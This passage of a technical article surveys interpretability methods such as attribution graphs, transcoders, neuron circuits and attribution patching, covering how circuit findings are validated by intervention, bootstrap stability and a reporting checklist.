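Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path carried the last digits and another the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit but giving the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the 9 in 59, it answered 91, although the same pattern would predict 92, so the graph identified the right path but not the exact result.

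They also removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation with the influence scores was 0.72. Influence has no sign, so this test doesn't show whether the graph got the direction of each effect right. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) checked signs in a related kind of graph and found that they matched for almost all of the 40 largest edges between layers in each graph. That test measured the target's pre-activation, so it left out the threshold.

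A third test made the same changes in the copy and the original and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. With that cosine, the error would be at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 however the responses were scaled, so the copy's response was roughly the right size but not quite in the right direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over later layers, especially in size, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen denominators are the cause.

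The case studies are weaker evidence than they may seem. The researchers kept attention patterns fixed, usually changed groups of features together, often reversed their activations instead of setting them to zero, and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Under these conditions a direct edge is almost certain to pass the test, because the intervention repeats the multiplication that produced the edge, so only effects further along a path are a meaningful test of the graph.

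An intervention can still provide strong evidence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes one on Haiku, which was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its graph included a Texas feature, and when researchers replaced it with a California feature, the model answered "Sacramento".

### How often features cross their thresholds

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the threshold problem in small Pythia models. Most of the sparse autoencoders were TopK autoencoders, which keep the k highest-scoring features at each word and set the rest to zero. The lowest score kept therefore acts as a threshold.

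Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. For one pair of layers, Li compared the predicted changes in activation with the true ones. Keeping the original set of active features gave a median error of 74% of the size of the true change. Adding the predicted change to every feature's score and selecting the top k again reduced the error to 12%.

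The jumps caused most of this error. On another Pythia model, the error with the original selection was 79% for TopK autoencoders but 7.5% for ReLU autoencoders at the same layers, because a ReLU feature starts from zero when it switches on. Li didn't report results for JumpReLU, but its activations jump at the threshold as TopK activations do.

However, reselecting features gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour, even though it predicted feature activations better. Li put the predicted activations back into the model and measured its preference for the correct verb form. The average error was 0.285 logits after reselecting features, 0.146 with the original selection, and 0.237 when predicting no change.

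This is because the model itself has no threshold at these points. When a feature switches on or off, the autoencoder's output jumps, but its reconstruction error also changes and cancels much of the jump. Li's test held the reconstruction error fixed, as an attribution graph does. Reapplying the thresholds is therefore better for predicting which features will switch, but the linear prediction was better for the model's output on the one task and pair of layers that Li tested.

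### Putting attention back

A graph built with frozen attention patterns can leave out the most important step. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained the attention scores as well. Before the softmax, a head's score is

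score = qᵀWk

where q and k are the residual streams at the word that is attending and the word that receives attention, and W is a fixed matrix. If q and k are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for biases and errors. Ge and colleagues had already used such pairs in GPT-2 small. Kamath and colleagues also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge.

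In the Sally example, the important heads responded to a feature for the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed this feature only in those heads' attention computation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. This required intervening on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When the other heads' attention was frozen, fewer than half as many were enough, probably because later heads compensate if their attention can change. Freezing attention can therefore make a mechanism look easier to disable than it is.

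The new method loses some of the linearity. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues placed sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of using transcoders. As a result, edges through the feed-forward layers are ordinary gradients again and may hold only close to the original activations. The pairs also explain a head's score for each word but not how the words compete in the softmax.

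*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplified the model by training GPT-2 further so that its heads used fewer connections. Covering 90% of the attribution then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of words and 3.4 times fewer heads. The resulting graphs describe the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

### The same output by a different route

A copy can also match the model's outputs while computing them differently. Suppose that A activates B in the model, and B activates C. A cross-layer transcoder can have A contribute directly to both B and C. The transcoder and the model agree as long as nobody changes B, but suppressing B switches off C in the model and not in the transcoder. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this kind of shortcut in a toy model with a known circuit, and found that the usual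 sparsity penalties can encourage it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. On one prompt, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, and the cross-layer version reduced this path to features in the first layer.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobian of one feed-forward layer in Gemma 3 4B with that of its transcoder. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3. Features that nearly copied a single neuron accounted for almost all of this agreement, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. The cosine includes directions in which real prompts may rarely move the model, so it could understate the agreement on real prompts. Still, error terms correct only a transcoder's output, so they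 leave any mismatch in its derivatives in place.

### Circuits made of neurons

Using the model's own neurons avoids the transcoder's errors. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did better than neurons whose weaker activations had been removed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, kept all the activations and chose neurons by their contribution to the answer. They froze attention and normalisation, and treated each activation function as multiplication by a constant, as relevance patching does.

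These neurons have no hard threshold, so the linear prediction is still approximate, but its error grows smoothly instead of jumping.

A circuit of about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B almost fully reproduced the model's preference for the right verb in a subject–verb agreement task when every other neuron was set to its average activation. Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of that model. They found 257 neurons with high scores and sorted 23 of them by hand into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

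Neurons are harder to read when a concept is very specific. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that responded to particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Neuron circuits also still have too many parts for a person to interpret easily, so Arora and colleagues call for better ways to group neurons and describe them automatically.

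## Confirming a finding by intervention and repetition

A ranking of components from attribution patching or a linearised copy of the model is a list of predictions about the effect of changing each one. Before claiming to have found a circuit, researchers should patch the top-ranked components, look for important ones that the ranking missed, and check whether they find the same circuit with other prompts and settings.

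### Looking for missed components

Patching the top-ranked components one at a time shows which of them have little actual effect on the output. Finding important components that the ranking missed is harder, and the simplest method is to patch a random sample of the remaining components.

Suppose a model has 1,000 components and a researcher has patched the 20 with the largest estimated effects. The researcher decides what counts as a large effect, picks 100 of the other 980 at random, patches each of them and finds no large effect. If 3% of the 980 had one, the sample would miss them all with a probability of about 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. At 95% confidence, then, at most about 3% of the rest, or 29 components, have a large effect. (Allowing for the fact that the sample never picks a component twice lowers the limit to 27.)

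This guarantee is weak because 29 missed components would outnumber the 20 the researcher found. Ruling out even one missed component at the same confidence would take 931 of the 980 patches.

The diagnostic in *AtP* gets more from each forward pass by patching many components together:

1. Patch the components with the largest estimates individually and set them aside.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with probability p. Patch the whole subset and record the change in the metric. Repeat this many times, with a new subset and a randomly chosen prompt pair each time.
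3. For each component, take the average change for subsets that include it and subtract the average for subsets that don't. If effects simply add up, this difference estimates the component's own effect.
4. Find the smallest effect θ that the data rule out for every component.

The last step uses a t-test on

t = (θ − |difference|) / standard error

Suppose a component is in 200 of 400 subsets. The average change is 3.1 with it and 3.0 without it, and the standard deviation is 1 in both groups. The difference is 0.1 and its standard error is also 0.1, so we can rule out an effect above about 0.27 at 95% confidence. The bound for the whole model is the largest of these upper limits across the unverified components. It needs no correction for the number of components, since a single component that fails the test is enough to raise the bound.

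*AtP* tried this in 2024 on Pythia models, after setting aside the top 1,024 components. On a single prompt pair, the bound settled at the effect of the largest missed component after fairly few subsets. Over a set of prompts, no large component had been missed, and the bound kept falling as the number of subsets grew. The test over the set of prompts also took far less computation than patching 1,024 components on every pair.

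The diagnostic's weak point is its assumption that effects add. If components interact in pairs, the expected difference is the component's own effect plus p times the sum of its interactions with the others. In the earlier example M = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), where only patching both components changes M, each gets an expected difference of −0.5 with p = 0.5, so the diagnostic would flag a redundant pair that individual patches miss. But interactions can also cancel a component's own effect. If that effect is 0.3 and the interactions total −3, the expected difference is zero at p = 0.1. A smaller p reduces this distortion but loosens the bound, because fewer subsets then contain any given component. Running the diagnostic at two values of p is sensible, because a difference that changes with p is a sign of interactions.

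### Separating true variation from gradient error

A component can pass all these checks on one set of prompts and matter much less on another. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and ask how much it would change with a different sample.

They first patched every edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one prompt at a time. For a typical edge, the standard deviation of the effect across prompts was about half the mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They attribute the increase to noise from the gradients.

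That explanation is probably incomplete. The estimates generally had smaller means and smaller standard deviations than the exact effects. If exact effects average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and the estimates average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6, the ratio of standard deviation to mean rises from 0.5 to 1.2 even though the estimates are less spread out. Saturation could shrink the mean like this. "Noise" is also a slightly misleading word for the error, because the same prompt gives essentially the same error every time.

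Estimates of an edge's effect can vary across prompts because the exact effect varies or because the gradient error does. When the exact effect varies, the model uses the edge more on some prompts than on others, and that spread is worth reporting. If the standard deviation is half the mean, averaging over 100 prompts gives a standard error of about 5% of the mean. Gradient error may not average out. If saturation makes the estimate too low on every prompt, adding prompts makes the average more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

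One can separate true variation across prompts from the gradient's error by patching a few dozen components on the same 50 prompts and subtracting each measured effect from the gradient estimate for that prompt. The spread of the measured effects is the true variation. The average of the differences is the gradient's bias, and their spread is the part of its error that depends on the prompt.

Averaging can also hide a real effect. *AtP* found a few components that responded only to one particular name. Such a component gets a low score when its effect is averaged over many names, even if the effect is measured exactly.

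### How much a circuit changes with the data

Méloux and colleagues built circuits with EAP-IG, the path-averaged version of attribution patching for edges, and varied the data in three ways. They made 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, allowing repeats. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

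| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
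| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Subject–verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |

The averages are 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. With an index of 0.56, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges. The paraphrase average leaves out subject–verb agreement. On the five rows with all three figures, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, in the same order.

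The gap is doubtful evidence for the conclusion Méloux and colleagues draw from it, that the general mechanism survives changes of wording better than changes in the sample. Two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size from the same source, so something else probably differed, such as the size or make-up of the datasets. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on the indirect-object task, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model's prediction on 66% of prompts, while the circuits from new datasets disagreed on only 15%.

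The choice of settings mattered at least as much. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they built seven greater-than circuits with different settings and took the most central one as a reference. Taking the median of EAP-IG's scores across prompts instead of the sum cut the overlap with the reference from 0.571 to 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the model on 20% of prompts, so neither was preferable on faithfulness. The indirect-object circuits also varied widely, but they had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so their variation is weak evidence of how much good circuits would vary.

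Across 330 greater-than circuits from GPT-2 small, made with many combinations of settings, only 464 of the 32,491 possible edges ever appeared. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits and just a few in more than 80%. A tiny change in score can add or remove an edge that is close to the cut-off, and the Jaccard index gives that edge the same weight as the most important one. Reporting how often each edge appears is therefore more informative than reporting a single circuit.

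Méloux and colleagues suggest a tentative standard of an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. Only one row of the table meets it.

### Circuits that recur for every task

Stability is not enough either, since a circuit can recur on every prompt just because its components are necessary for everything the model does. Li and Subramani (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that included addition, the indirect-object task and science questions.

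For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They measured how much of each example's circuit the task circuit covered. Then they set the task circuit to zero and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from removing another task's circuit.

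| Unit | Method | Median share covered by the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and feed-forward blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components were consistent but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits were task-specific but hardly consistent, and circuits of sparse autoencoder features, which the researchers tested only in Gemma 2 2B, gave much the same results.

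Part of the result for whole components follows from the size of the units. Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward blocks and 208 attention heads, so a circuit with 10% of them has about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, more than 90% of the average EAP-IG circuit consisted of feed-forward blocks. Such a circuit must include most of the 26 blocks, whatever the task. Even two sets of 22 blocks chosen at random from the 26 would have a Jaccard index of about 0.73.

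The choice of method also affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Anyone who claims that a circuit performs a particular task should therefore remove an unrelated task's circuit as a control, and build the circuit with a second method.

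### Looking for consistency in the gradients

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*, 2026) tried to build consistency into the search itself. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, needs paraphrases of a prompt but no corrupted version of it. For each of 100 examples, it averages the model's weight gradients over five paraphrases. It then groups the weights by layer and type, and finds the few directions that account for 95% of the squared size of each group's gradients. A head scores highly if its group's gradients point in similar directions across examples and the head has a large share of those directions.

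On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the new method's top ten heads all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified by hand, as did EAP-IG's top ten. Over the full ranking, the new method had an average precision of 0.694, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the attribution-patching methods, mostly because it ranked repetition-detecting heads too low. On three of the other eleven tasks, it needed 20 to 40 heads to remove as much of the behaviour as EAP-IG did with its top 5 to 15.

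One comparison method ranked heads only by how consistently their gradients pointed the same way. On nine of the twelve tasks, it did no better than a random order for most circuit sizes, which shows that consistent gradients are not necessarily relevant. Averaging over paraphrases also cannot recover an effect that is saturated on all of them. With this method, researchers don't need to design a corrupted prompt during the search, but Zhang and colleagues still had to patch the heads to check the ranking.

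### What direct patching leaves open

A direct patch is a better reference than a gradient because it makes the full change, but it tests only a narrow question that the researcher defines.

The replacement prompt determines which components can show an effect. In the Barcelona and Beijing pair from *AtP*, a component that detects that a country should come next has nearly the same activation in both prompts, so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the model depends on it heavily. For the same reason, a head's query can look unimportant when it is similar in both prompts. The strength of the corruption matters too. When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompt embeddings, the circuits changed with the amount of noise.

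The result also depends on the metric. If a patch lowers the logits of "Mary" and "John" by 3 each, the logit difference stays the same, although the model may now prefer a different word. The log-probability of "Mary" would reflect the change. Scores that divide by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs become unreliable when the gap is small. On two greater-than tasks in Pythia-160M, Zhang and colleagues found that every method's scores fell far outside the usual range of 0 to 1, as did those of a random ranking.

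Patching one component at a time also misses redundancy, but 1,000 components form 499,500 pairs, which is too many to test. A practical compromise is to patch all the verified components together and compare the joint effect with the sum of their individual effects. If the individual effects of 20 components add up to 5 but patching them together changes the metric by 8, the components interact, and their individual effects shouldn't be reported without the joint effect.

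One could instead measure only a component's direct effect on the output, so that later layers cannot compensate. This takes little computation, but it assigns zero to every component that affects the output only through other components, including all those at positions before the last word of the prompt.

### What to report

In their July 2026 checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask for the question (the model, output and features), the method, and the evidence. Some items are easy to overlook, such as whether the output is a logit or a probability, and whether someone clipped the scores, smoothed them or took their absolute values before drawing the map. The checklist covers input explanations but not circuits, numerical precision or the derivative at a kink, which the table adds.

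| Item | Saliency map | Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The class, and whether the score is a logit or a probability | The metric and the answers it compares |
| Units | Pixels, regions or words, and any processing before display | Heads, neurons, features or edges, and the cut-off for including them |
| Precision and kinks | Number of bits, the derivative of ReLU at zero, and any exact zeros | The same, if the model or its autoencoders use ReLUs |
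| Comparison | Baseline and number of steps, or noise scale and number of copies | Replacement prompts and patching direction |
| Direct check | Change in the score after covering the highlighted region | Share of components patched directly, and their joint effect |
| What the method may have missed | Distance at which the gradient's prediction is off by 10% | Result of a random sample or of the subset diagnostic |
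| Control | Map from a network with random weights | Effect of removing a random circuit of the same size, and another task's circuit |
| Repetition | Agreement between maps from different seeds and settings | Overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and how often each edge appears |

Such a report can be only a few lines long, like Sarpong and Commey's example for an image classifier, which includes a blurred baseline, 200 integration steps and an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. The core of an invented report for a circuit might read: "We measured the logit difference between two names, swapped the names in the replacement prompt, and patched corrupted activations into the clean run. We patched 20 of 1,000 components individually. None of 100 others chosen at random had an effect above 0.1 logits, so we missed at most 29 components with such an effect, at 95% confidence.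 Mean overlap was 0.72 across 100 bootstrap samples, below the suggested 0.8."
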